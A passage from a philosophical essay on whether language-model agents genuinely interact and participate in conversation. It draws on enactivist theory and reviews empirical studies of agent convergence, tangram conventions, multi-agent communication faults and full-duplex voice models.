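p(y | hₜ),

and hₜ₊₁ is hₜ with y added at the end. A small invented case shows how much this can matter. Suppose a transcript contains one "sofa" and one "couch", and each agent chooses between the words in proportion to how often each has occurred so far. If the next mention is "sofa", the one after it is "sofa" with a probability of 2/3, and the one after that with a probability of 3/4. The first three new mentions therefore all agree in 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2 of conversations, against 1/4 if the agents tossed coins. One pair may end up saying "sofa" nearly every time and another pair "couch", although all four agents have the same weights.

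But this history is in the transcript, not in the agents. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of telling a model that Google has a new chief executive. The model can use the fact for the rest of the session, but not with the next user. Some agents also save notes and retrieve them later, which adds text to later queries but doesn't change the weights. If someone deletes the transcript and the notes, the agent is exactly as it was before the conversation. In the finger-movement experiments, by contrast, people did not return to their own starting pace after closing their eyes.

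A fixed model also makes it easy to analyze the two agents separately. The probability of a whole conversation is the product of the probabilities of its turns, each of which depends on one agent's model and the transcript so far. Anyone with both models can therefore calculate the probability of any conversation without running the pair together. The evolved neurons that oscillate only when coupled could also be analyzed separately.

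### Do agents converge as people do?

Chaiyakul and colleagues measured how two agents' talk changes with the task. Their measure, *convergence entropy*, compares two utterances, x and y. For each word in x, a program finds the word in y that is closest in meaning, using a language model that turns words in context into lists of numbers. It converts the distance between the two words into a probability P that they mean the same, which is near 1 for a close match, and calculates

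H(x;y) = −Σ P log P.

Dividing the sum by the length of x adjusts for long turns, and a low result is meant to show that the utterances converge. With natural logarithms, a perfect match (P = 1) adds 0 to the sum, a match with P = 0.9 adds 0.09, and one with P = 0.5 adds 0.35. But a word with P = 0.01, which has no counterpart in y, adds only 0.05, so low values indicate convergence only if most words have a fairly close match. The probabilities also don't add up to 1, so the measure, unlike Shannon's, is not the entropy of a set of alternatives. The researchers find single values hard to interpret and look mainly at how the values change as utterances get further apart.

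The study gave agents 30 topics and three tasks. For example, agents might debate whether golf is a sport, explain why it is one, or decide together whether it is. Each agent gave five replies per conversation. The study used two small models of the time, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini. Based on research on people, the researchers expected agents to converge most when seeking agreement and least when debating. In the conversations about sport, debates did drift fastest and joint decisions slowest, but each average covers only six conversations.

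Pooling all the topics, the researchers tested whether a simple statistical classifier could identify a conversation's task from its pattern of convergence. It was right for 57 of the 90 Gemini conversations (63%), compared with the 30 expected from guessing. It recognised 83% of the debates but often confused explaining with deciding. For GPT-4o mini it was right for 43 (48%), and the researchers attribute the difference to that model's habit of replying as a helpful assistant whatever the task.

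The prompt names the task, so the agents' words would probably differ between a debate and an explanation even if one agent wrote both sides. The study has no control with shuffled partners to rule this out and no human conversations on the same tasks, a gap the researchers acknowledge. It shows that the task measurably affects the agents' talk, but not that the effect comes from how they respond to each other.

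Mayor and colleagues compared agents with people using telephone calls from the Switchboard collection, in which strangers discuss a set topic. They had four models simulate calls with the same topics and with speakers of the same age, sex and education. GPT-4 and Claude simulated 400 calls each, and the other two models 200 each. The researchers scored how similar neighbouring turns were in meaning and grammar, early and later in each call.

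| | People | GPT-4 | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per turn | 14 | 53 | 84 | 17 |
| Similarity of meaning, early → later | 0.57 → 0.55 | 0.80 → 0.83 | 0.83 → 0.85 | 0.57 → 0.55 |
| Similarity of grammar, early → later | 0.16 → 0.14 | 0.28 → 0.33 | 0.36 → 0.40 | 0.14 → 0.15 |
| "Uh-huh" per 100 words | 1.03 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

The table gives the first batch of calls from each model. The GPT-4 and Claude agents resembled each other far more than people do, and grew more alike as they talked. Pickering and Garrod's alignment model predicts this for human conversation, but the agents, rather than the people, behaved this way. Much of the similarity came from eager agreement, since GPT-4 began 24% of its turns with "absolutely". When the researchers told the models to use words such as "oh" and "uh-huh", Claude began 77% of its turns with "oh". An "uh-huh"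 often opened a long speech, whereas listeners on the telephone usually say it by itself and let the other person continue.

Vicuna, an older and smaller model, came closest to people on most of these measures. But it failed to produce single turns on request, so the researchers let it write both sides of each call in one go. The calls that most resembled human conversation therefore did not involve two agents. Because the models differed in other ways too, the comparison can't show that writing both sides makes calls more lifelike. It does show that a lifelike transcript is poor evidence of interaction.

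Human judges could not reliably distinguish four-turn snippets of the simulated calls from snippets of real ones. Given excerpts of about 400 words, they judged 64% of the real calls and 29% of the simulated ones to be human.

These models are now well out of date, but later studies report related differences. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) found that models simulating group discussions used significantly fewer words of disagreement and negation than people. *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (2026) reports that simulated conversations contain far fewer misunderstandings, interruptions and similar episodes than human ones when the prompt doesn't ask for them, and that other set-ups can produce too many of some kinds. A shortage of misunderstandings is a serious difference for the enactivists,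 who think constant partial misunderstanding is why people keep talking.

Agents adapt to each other's style. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026), pairs of agents played roles of unequal status, such as a head teacher and a teacher, in 1,270 conversations. The agents coordinated strongly on eight markers of style, except for GPT models, which coordinated less. Both the higher- and lower-status speakers adapted, and the difference between them was smaller than it is among people.

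### A convention made from a transcript

The clearest sign that a pair of agents can develop conventions together comes from a game with tangrams, ambiguous figures made of simple geometric shapes. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026), pairs played 50 rounds with the same ten figures. In each round, one player described a figure, the other tried to pick it from a grid, and both then learned the correct answer. They swapped roles after each round. Some pairs were two people, some were two copies of GPT-5, and some were a person and GPT-5.

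| | Two people | Two copies of GPT-5 | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choices, first ten rounds | 81% | 56% | 54% |
| Correct choices, last ten rounds | 93% | 99% | about 70% |
| Words per description, first ten rounds | 20 | 58 | in between |
| Words per description, last ten rounds | 6 | 56 | about 30 |

Jones and colleagues also measured the overlap between each description and the pair's previous description of the same figure, dividing the number of shared words by the number of distinct words in the two combined. "Leaping dancer" and "leaping dancer with raised arm" share two of five words, an overlap of 0.4. Overlap rose from 0.23 to 0.43 for pairs of people, and reached about twice the human level for pairs of GPT-5.

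The two copies of GPT-5 bear on Maturana's remark that communication is trivial once sender and receiver match. The copies were identical, yet they chose the wrong figure in 44% of the early rounds. They needed a shared history to do better, but a growing text was enough, without any change to their weights. Their convention also looks unlike a human one, since the descriptions hardly got shorter. Each word takes people effort, which gives them a reason to be brief that the model lacks.

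However, a similar study by Zeng and colleagues, in which one partner did all the describing, found that pairs of models got worse over the rounds.

More surprisingly, mixed pairs did worse than pairs of people. People did well with people and GPT-5 did well with GPT-5, so mixed pairs should have done well too if success depended only on the individual players. People mostly used analogies, such as "the ice skater", while GPT-5 listed shapes. When playing with a person, GPT-5 was also no more likely to keep a description that had worked than one that had failed. In a second experiment, GPT-5 was told to use short analogies, and its messages became as brief as people's, but mixed pairs still did worse than pairs of people. Jones and colleagues suggest that partners need to share ways of interpreting figures as well as a style. The outcome depends on the pair, as with the two pedestrians in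 a corridor, but each player's separate habits may still explain it.

### Where a message fails

Many of the jobs that engineers give to teams of agents have a right answer, as each round of the tangram game does. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, use information theory to work out why such teams fail when each agent holds part of the evidence. They distinguish three faults. A message may be *insufficient* because its form discards information the decision needs, the sender may not *select* the relevant evidence, or the recipient may not *use* the evidence it receives.

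In the paper's example of the first fault, one agent knows which type of connector a customer ordered and another knows which type the warehouse delivered. Each connector is equally likely to be either of two types, independently of the other. If the agents send each other only their estimates of the probability that the order is right, both correctly send 50%, whatever type they know, and the team's uncertainty about the order stays at 1 bit. If they send the types, it falls to 0. Sending only estimates loses the whole bit, even though the estimates are accurate and the channel is perfect. In a fuller version, with capacity and temperature as well as connectors, combining the estimates gave 44 right answers out of 60, while forwarding the specifications gave 60.

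For the second fault, one agent holds a manual with a yes-or-no entry for each error code, and the other knows which code has come up. With 64 codes, a holder who doesn't know the code has to send all 64 bits to be sure of including the right entry. If the other agent asks first, the question takes log₂ 64 = 6 bits and the answer takes one. With messages limited to 64 tokens, asking first gave 100 right answers out of 100, and sending as much of the manual as would fit gave 74. Interaction helped here because the holder didn't know what the other agent needed, so the benefit doesn't depend on jointly created meaning. It disappeared when the holder packed the whole manual into a compact encoding. Agents also don't always ask. Gemma, a smaller model, left out the code in 32 of 50 exchanges.

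The third fault, in which the recipient's own processing determines what effect a message has, is the one Maturana would have expected. The packed manual with 1,024 entries reached the recipient in full, but the recipient used it correctly in only 22 of 25 cases. When Chu and Shen gave the same model eight times as much room to reason about the same messages, it was right in all 25.

The transmission view works well here because Chu and Shen fixed the possible messages, their probabilities and the right answers beforehand. An engineer can use it to tell whether to change the message format, the procedure or the recipient, which the team's score alone would not show. Nobody could have fixed these in advance for the engagement gift, because the giver and her friend were still settling what a refusal meant.

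### Models that listen while they speak

Speech removes some of the limits of text. The first voice systems converted speech to text, passed it to a language model and converted the reply back to speech. Later systems processed audio directly but still took turns with the user, relying on a small program called a turn detector that predicted when the user had finished. Early predictions cut people off, and late ones made the system seem sluggish.

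OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) presents a *full-duplex* model, one that listens and speaks at the same time. It can decide many times a second whether to speak, wait, pause or interrupt. OpenAI opened it to outside developers in September 2026. According to *Constructing Dynamic Conversations with Neural Back-channel Generation and Voice-line Scheduling* (2026), full-duplex models process two streams of audio tokens at once, one for each speaker.

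Such a model and its user are much closer to being coupled than text agents are, because each can affect the other in the middle of a sentence. Silence can also affect the model, which receives it as part of the sound. The turns are partly an observer's construction. Uberti and Malkani (2026) explain in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that GPT-Live's conversation has no fixed turns, but the chat display and the safety systems need them. A separate program therefore works out afterwards whose turn it was, and treats the latest message as provisional because more speech may change it.

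*DuplexAct* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 full-duplex models, not including GPT-Live, on eight conversational actions, such as waiting, taking a turn and stopping when interrupted. It scored whether each model acted at the right moment and whether what it did next made sense. All ten models tested on stopping did so at least 94% of the time. But 12 of the 14 produced a listener's "uh-huh" in fewer than 4% of the places that called for one, and the best did so in 31%.

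The second score is more revealing. When a user's brief remark meant that the model should go on but simplify what it was saying, models kept talking 89% of the time, but they simplified in only 6% of those cases. *Controlling Backchannels in Streamable Full-duplex Models* (Züfle, Polák and colleagues, 2026) improved timing by adding a small component that predicts from the model's internal states when an "uh-huh" should come. Human raters judged the results on a par with real ones, but a well-timed "uh-huh" doesn't show that the listener has understood.

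### Partner or document

Using video recordings, Klowait and Erofeeva (2026), in *Nonhuman situational enmeshments*, found that people using ChatGPT alternate between treating it as a lively, human-like conversation partner and treating it as a fixed document. Its role depends on how they fit it into the timing of what they are doing. For example, someone might ask it a question and wait for the reply as they would with a person, then a minute later scroll through the same reply as if it were a printed recipe.

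This complicates any general answer about whether people interact with such systems. The model produces text the same way in both cases, but the person uses it differently. A chatbot's reply can become part of a conversation if the reader answers it, but a letter from a dead landlord can't, however the reader treats it.

Gvoždiak (2026), in *Pragmatics beyond Humans*, describes a related mismatch between two senses of "context". Engineers use the word for the text a model can take in at once, which keeps growing, but people share less context with a model than with a human partner. Someone can paste all of a family's messages into a chat, but the model still won't have shared the family's experiences.

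### Replacing the partner with a recording

The double-monitor studies replaced a live mother with a recording of her, and the same substitution would work with artificial agents. The following test is an illustration, not a published experiment.

Suppose two text agents, A and B, plan a dinner in five turns each, and a program saves B's turns. The program then restarts A with the same prompt and gives it B's saved turns one at a time, whatever A writes. If the program also repeats the random choices it made when picking A's words, A will write the same words as before, barring tiny numerical differences between computers. This result is certain in advance, as it was for the evolved neuron that received its recorded input again.

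If A's random choices are new, A may ask about dessert where it first asked about soup, and the recorded B will still answer about soup. Suppose each recorded reply has a 0.9 probability of making sense after A's new turn. Five replies then all make sense with a probability of 0.9⁵ = 0.59, and twenty with a probability of 0.12. A's only clue is that the answers don't fit. The researcher would count how often A questions them and compare this with a live partner instructed to change the subject now and then. Agents that agree so readily and rarely show misunderstanding might well carry on as if nothing were wrong, but this is a guess.

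For a full-duplex speech agent, an exact repeat again changes nothing. With new random choices, the recording would stop fitting the agent's behavior much sooner. If the agent makes five decisions a second, and each has a 1% chance of making the recording stop fitting, only 0.99³⁰⁰, or 5%, of recordings would still fit after a minute. The clues would also be different, because the recorded person would keep talking when the agent interrupted and leave gaps for answers the agent wasn't giving, much as the recorded mothers smiled at the wrong moments.

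Engineers have already built most of the equipment for a replay test. Before releasing GPT-Live, OpenAI sent it audio from users who were talking to the older voice system, and those users heard nothing that GPT-Live produced. Uberti and Malkani report what OpenAI learned about capacity, delays and lost connections. Comparing GPT-Live's speech in those sessions with its speech in live ones would be a large-scale replay test. Dong and colleagues used fixed recordings to test four of their eight actions, including waiting and taking a turn. The other four involve one side interrupting the other, so they needed a simulated user that timed recorded remarks to fit what the model was saying.

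If an agent behaved differently with live and recorded partners, this would show that its behaviour is sensitive to whether the partner responds. The mismatch might still not matter to the agent as it did to the babies, which raises the separate question of whether such systems mean anything by what they say.

A last variation replaces one of the participants halfway through. Suppose two copies of GPT-5 have played forty rounds of the tangram game, and one is swapped for a fresh copy that receives the transcript and pictures from those rounds. The fresh copy is in exactly the same position as the one it replaced, and the pair's convention survives the swap. OpenAI does something similar during long calls. When a conversation becomes too long for GPT-Live to process, a second copy receives a shortened version of the history and takes over without a break, so the user continues talking to a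 copy that took no part in the first half.

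## Could an artificial agent count as a participant?

When OpenAI's system replaces one copy of a speech model with another in the middle of a call, nothing bad happens to the first copy. Many enactivists would say that this copy was never a participant. De Jaegher and Di Paolo require the parties to a social interaction to be autonomous, and a system that loses nothing by stopping is not autonomous. Others who share much of their theory think language models have shown that this view is too narrow.

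### Simulating an interaction and having one

When the model Vicuna wrote both sides of a telephone call, it only simulated an interaction, because there was no second party for the first to affect. The GPT-4 calls also simulated conversations between strangers, but they were real exchanges between programs, because two agents took turns and affected each other through the transcript.

Whether a program has a property or only represents it depends on the property. Two simulated robots that continually change each other's variables really are coupled, even if the "sound" between them is only a number. Running out of energy, by contrast, happens to a physical thing, so a simulated battery can go flat while the laptop running the simulation is fully charged.

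Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, report that enactivists disagree about whether a computer model of an autonomous system could itself be autonomous. They treat simulations as thought experiments whose consequences follow from the modeller's premises but are hard to foresee. They also allow that living agency may need particular materials and flows of energy as well as the right organisation. If so, no program could have it, however good the model.

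### Design principles for enactive AI

Froese and Ziemke asked what robots would need before anything could matter to them. They discuss a robot with two inputs that stand for hunger and thirst. These inputs affect what the robot does, but in their view it is only a metaphor to say that the robot drinks because it wants to stop being thirsty. The thirst input is one more signal between its sensors and motors. They follow the philosopher Hans Jonas, who observed that a feedback device such as a target-seeking torpedo exists whether it is running or switched off, while an organism has to keep going to exist and so has something to be concerned about.

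They propose two design principles:

- The system must be able to generate its own identity as a system, at some level of description.
- The system must be able to actively regulate its sensing and moving in relation to a *viability constraint*, a limit it has to stay within.

Froese and Ziemke think sense-making requires both autonomy and what Di Paolo called adaptivity, and they expect the list of requirements to grow.

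They call the first principle the hard problem of enactive AI because it seems to rule out the usual ways of building agents. An engineer who designs a robot has already decided what it is. Artificial evolution doesn't avoid this problem, since the search program requires ready-made individuals to score and copy. The designer would instead have to set up an environment in which an agent forms itself.

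The second principle is much easier to satisfy if the designer may choose the limit. Di Paolo evolved simulated robots to approach lights while keeping each neuron's firing rate within a set range. Whenever a neuron left that range, a rule changed the strength of its incoming connections. Di Paolo then swapped the robots' left and right light sensors. At first the robots avoided the lights, which pushed their neurons out of range. The rule kept changing the connections until the firing settled back into range, and some robots then approached lights again. They also adapted to other disruptions they had never encountered.

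It might matter who sets the limit. Paul Bourgine and John Stewart proposed a definition of cognition under which a robot that moves around on a table and must neither stop nor fall off is cognitive. Froese and Ziemke reply that the experimenter could add a rule that the robot must stay on the left half of the table. The robot would then count as cognitive on the left and not on the right, although crossing the middle makes no difference to it.

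This is a good objection to letting any rule count. It doesn't show that only self-made limits give rise to meaning, and Froese and Ziemke concede in a footnote that their view does not follow by logical necessity. They ask readers to judge it by the coherence of the whole theory, which won't persuade someone who finds a rival theory equally coherent. The phrase "at some level of description" is also a problem, because enactivists already call the encounter between two people stuck in a corridor autonomous, although nothing is good or bad for the encounter. Suppose a language-model agent acts on its own notes and rewrites them, and the notes expire unless it renews them. The notes and the activity then sustain each other and stop together, much as the sidestepping and the blocked path do. Anyone who counts the encounter as autonomous but not the agent needs to explain the difference.

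### What language models lack

Birhane and McGann (2024) argue that inflated claims about language models rest on the mistaken assumptions that a language is a distinct and complete thing that a model could capture, and that data could contain all of it. They hold that language is something people do, with three characteristics that language models lack. It is *embodied*, meaning it depends on the abilities and history of a body. It is *participatory*, meaning more than one party regulates the activity. And it is *precarious*, meaning it can break down, with consequences for those involved.

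Their example is *algospeak*, the altered vocabulary that people use online to get past moderation software. Someone who wants to talk about suicide on a platform that suppresses the word may write "unalive". The writer may be looking for help, or may earn a living from videos that the platform could hide. If the software starts to catch the new word, people need another that other users will understand and the software won't detect, and no collection of past text contains it. A language model may learn "unalive" from what people wrote, but it had no post that the platform could hide.

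The example supports precariousness better than it supports the other two conditions. A model can explain algospeak and suggest new terms, so it differs from users in what it has at stake, not in its skill with the words. The example also suits the code model fairly well, because "unalive" is a code that users share and the software, for a while, lacks. The software has nothing at stake either, yet there would be no algospeak without it, so a system to which nothing matters can help to bring new meanings about.

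*Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) treats the three conditions as a specification for engineers. By its definition, an artificial agent has linguistic agency only if it is embodied, takes part in language and is precarious, all within one continuing history. None of the existing families of systems that the paper compares qualifies. Embodied conversational agents meet every condition except precariousness. Agents that keep internal quantities in balance are embodied and precarious but do not take part in language. Personal assistants with lasting memories meet only the language condition, and Birhane and McGann would dispute even that, since they deny that language models participate.

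The paper proposes an embodied agent that can die. Such an agent could behave differently from one that cannot. But whether its death would matter to the agent itself is the same question as the one about the table, because the engineer decides what counts as dying.

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, reach a similar verdict by a different list. An agent, on their account, must meet three conditions:

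- *Individuality*: it produces or sustains itself as something distinct from its surroundings.
- *Normativity*: its own activity determines what is good or bad for it.
- *Interactional asymmetry*: it is the source of what it does. A patient whom a nurse turns over in bed has moved, and may be better off, but has not acted.

ChatGPT fails the individuality condition, they argue, because it depends on outside people and machines to keep existing, and the hardware is unaffected by what it computes. It is even hard to say what the individual would be, since the candidates include the network, the text passing through it and the computer running it. ChatGPT fails the normativity condition because others chose the standard by which its training measured error. They add that a model never realises its mistakes unless someone prompts it to, but this claim is out of date, because current reasoning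 models often correct themselves partway through an answer.

Barandiaran and Almendros are less strict about the third condition, that an agent must be the source of what it does. A bare model only responds to a prompt, but they accept that memory, plans, tools and steps in which the model evaluates its own work bring it closer to meeting this condition. An agent that works for hours after a single instruction comes even closer, though this doesn't give it a stake in the work.

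### A conversation with one person in it

Barandiaran and Almendros nevertheless think that people can have genuine conversational experiences with a language model, which they call an "interlocutor automaton" and a "library-that-talks". Their explanation starts from something people do without computers, such as rehearsing an argument with an absent friend and supplying the friend's half as well. With a chatbot, the replies come from outside, and the person supplies only the sense that somebody is making them.

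A person's sense of interacting with a partner is poor evidence that there is one. In the touch experiments, some players clearly felt their partner's presence when they were touching something else. In *Interactional foundations for critical AI literacies*, Dingemanse (2026) argues that the fluent output, tuned overconfidence and interactive design of language technologies exploit the habits people use to interpret one another, and that researchers are as susceptible as everyone else.

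Fenoglio's *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) gives a non-enactive reason for denying that the model is a full participant. Suppose a chatbot tells Anna that her landlord died in April, when he died in March. Anna can reject the statement, and somebody may have to answer for it if she relied on it, but the chatbot has not broken any commitment. According to Fenoglio, only the human side judges what is correct and bears responsibility, and the output counts for something only if people take it up. Better models would not change this, because full participation depends on a speaker's position among others, not its abilities. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system such a position.

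This is a plausible account of what it takes to give one's word and be held to it, but it is too demanding as an account of interaction. The babies in the double-monitor studies could not undertake commitments either, and they were plainly interacting with their mothers.

Durt, Froese and Fuchs argue in *Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use* that a model's replies can make sense even if nobody is speaking, because of the people who wrote its training text. They asked the 2020 model GPT-3 a question from a survey about the Covid pandemic, and its answer described feeling more anxious and having intrusive thoughts about the virus. Readers can easily identify with the answer, although nobody had those feelings. People's experience shapes how they use words, so their writing contains patterns that a model can extract and rearrange into text that makes new sense to readers.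 Durt and colleagues say human speech is also like making a collage out of familiar pieces.

Their description of spontaneous speech also helps the enactivists. A speaker may begin with only a vague direction in mind, and the first words open up some continuations and rule out others. Neither the content nor the intention has to be fixed at the start. But a language model also builds up its text piece by piece, each piece limited by what came before, so this feature of speech can't distinguish people from models.

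Gregoromichelaki and Mills prefer not to draw a sharp distinction. They argue that agency comes in degrees and in non-biological forms, depending on what a system is used for, how much people intervene and what the others involved can do. On this view, a language model gains some agency by being part of a larger system that includes its users. They also stress that most models stop learning when training ends, whereas people learn in the course of everything they do. Their position avoids an arbitrary boundary, but it gives no way to measure degrees of agency. They also trace the basis of agency to elementary material processes, so granting a model some agency does little to show that it can participate in a conversation.

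The remaining condition for participation is experience. The astrophysicist Adam Frank, writing for Big Think, objects to calling chatbots' errors hallucinations because, he argues, everything else a mind does depends on experience, and chatbots have none.

| Assumption | Can an artificial agent have it? | Who argues so |
|---|---|---|
| Ongoing coupling | Yes, in robots that sense and move, simulated or real. Text agents only exchange finished turns. | Froese and Ziemke, on robots |
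| History-dependence | In part. Earlier text changes later replies, but the trained network usually stays the same. | Gregoromichelaki and Mills |
| Regulation of the interaction | Yes, relative to a limit that a designer sets. Language models do some of it. | Froese and Ziemke; Barandiaran and Almendros on language models |
| Precariousness | A simulation can represent it. Language models lack it. | Birhane and McGann; Barandiaran and Almendros. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* proposes to engineer it. |
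| Bodily need | Only represented, for example as a hunger signal. | Froese and Ziemke |
| Lived experience | Lacking, on the usual enactive view, though a model can describe it fluently. | Frank; Durt and colleagues. Froese now has doubts. |

### Froese's dilemma

Tom Froese contributed to several of these positions. He wrote the design principles with Ziemke, and an earlier version of his paper with Durt and Fuchs was titled *Against AI Understanding and Sentience*. Enactivists had long held that a system without a living being's perspective could not have the linguistic competence that language models display. In *Sense-Making Reconsidered*, Froese argues that they must now accept either that the models make sense of things without a biological body or that such competence doesn't require sense-making.

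Froese is arguing against *The Blind Spot* (2024), in which Frank, the physicist Marcelo Gleiser and the philosopher Evan Thompson maintain that no AI system comes close to realising relevance, that is, picking out what matters in a situation. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had made the classic case for this. He thought the real obstacle for AI was knowing which facts bear on the situation at hand, not storing millions of them. Froese replies that this position drew much of its force from the failures of earlier systems, and that language models have overcome the problem in practice. Durt and colleagues had already conceded that the models seem to know, in many situations, which facts are relevant.

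Froese thinks it would be worse to separate competence from sense-making. If something can be so skilled with language without having a perspective on anything, it becomes harder to insist that human thinking is bound up with lived experience. He therefore proposes recognising language models as a new, non-biological kind of sense-maker with its own technological form of embodiment. Enactivists could then work out which features of sense-making are universal and which belong only to organic life.

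The alternative is less damaging to enactivism than he suggests. If models use language well without making sense of anything, that would refute the prediction that no machine could do so, but not the claim that people use language by making sense of things. Pocket calculators multiply without any idea of quantity, but nobody concludes that children who learn to multiply have no idea of quantity either.

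If patterns in text are enough for a machine to hold an ordinary conversation, enactivists would lose an argument. As long as machines failed at this, enactivists could say that only a theory that includes sense-making could explain how people succeed. A critic could then ask whether patterns in text are also enough for people. Enactivists would need evidence from studies of people, rather than from the failures of machines, that sense-making helps explain how people converse.

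The dilemma leaves out another possibility. The models learned from text by people who did make sense of things, so their competence may depend on those people's sense-making. This is close to what Durt and colleagues say, and it resembles the enactive answer about letters and recordings. This explanation would fail if artificial agents developed a rich language among themselves without learning from human text. The agents in language games needed no such text, but they only name objects.

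Froese's own choice also raises a problem. If a model counts as a sense-maker just because it uses language well, rather than because anything matters to its own continuation, then "competent language requires sense-making" becomes true by definition and explains nothing. Froese would need some sign other than language use that things matter to a model. He would also have to say what the sense-maker is, since conversations leave the trained network unchanged and its running copies are interchangeable.

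Millikan's theory, which derives content from a history of selection, has less difficulty with artificial agents. Training also keeps some settings of a network and discards others according to their effects, so on her view it might give a model's outputs functions, and therefore content, without making the model a sense-maker. The model's statements to Anna about her landlord could then be true or false, but that would not settle whether the model takes part in the conversation as she does.

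These questions become more distinct if Anna asks a chatbot to help her write to her landlord's daughter before deciding whether to mention a deposit the landlord never returned. The first draft leaves it out. Reading it, Anna finds that she does want to mention the deposit, but gently, and two drafts later she has a sentence that she means. Barandiaran and Almendros call this kind of agency "midtended", because the model contributes to forming the person's intention as well as carrying it out.

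A tossed coin can also show someone what they wanted, but it doesn't respond to what they say about the result. The chatbot's drafts do respond to what Anna says, so the exchange may be part of how she came to mean what she wrote. If that is right, enactivists can keep their claim that meaning takes shape in interaction while denying that the chatbot makes sense of anything. They would have to drop the requirement that both sides be autonomous, at least for exchanges like this one. Only Anna would still have anything at stake, since she would have to deal with the consequences if the letter offended the daughter.
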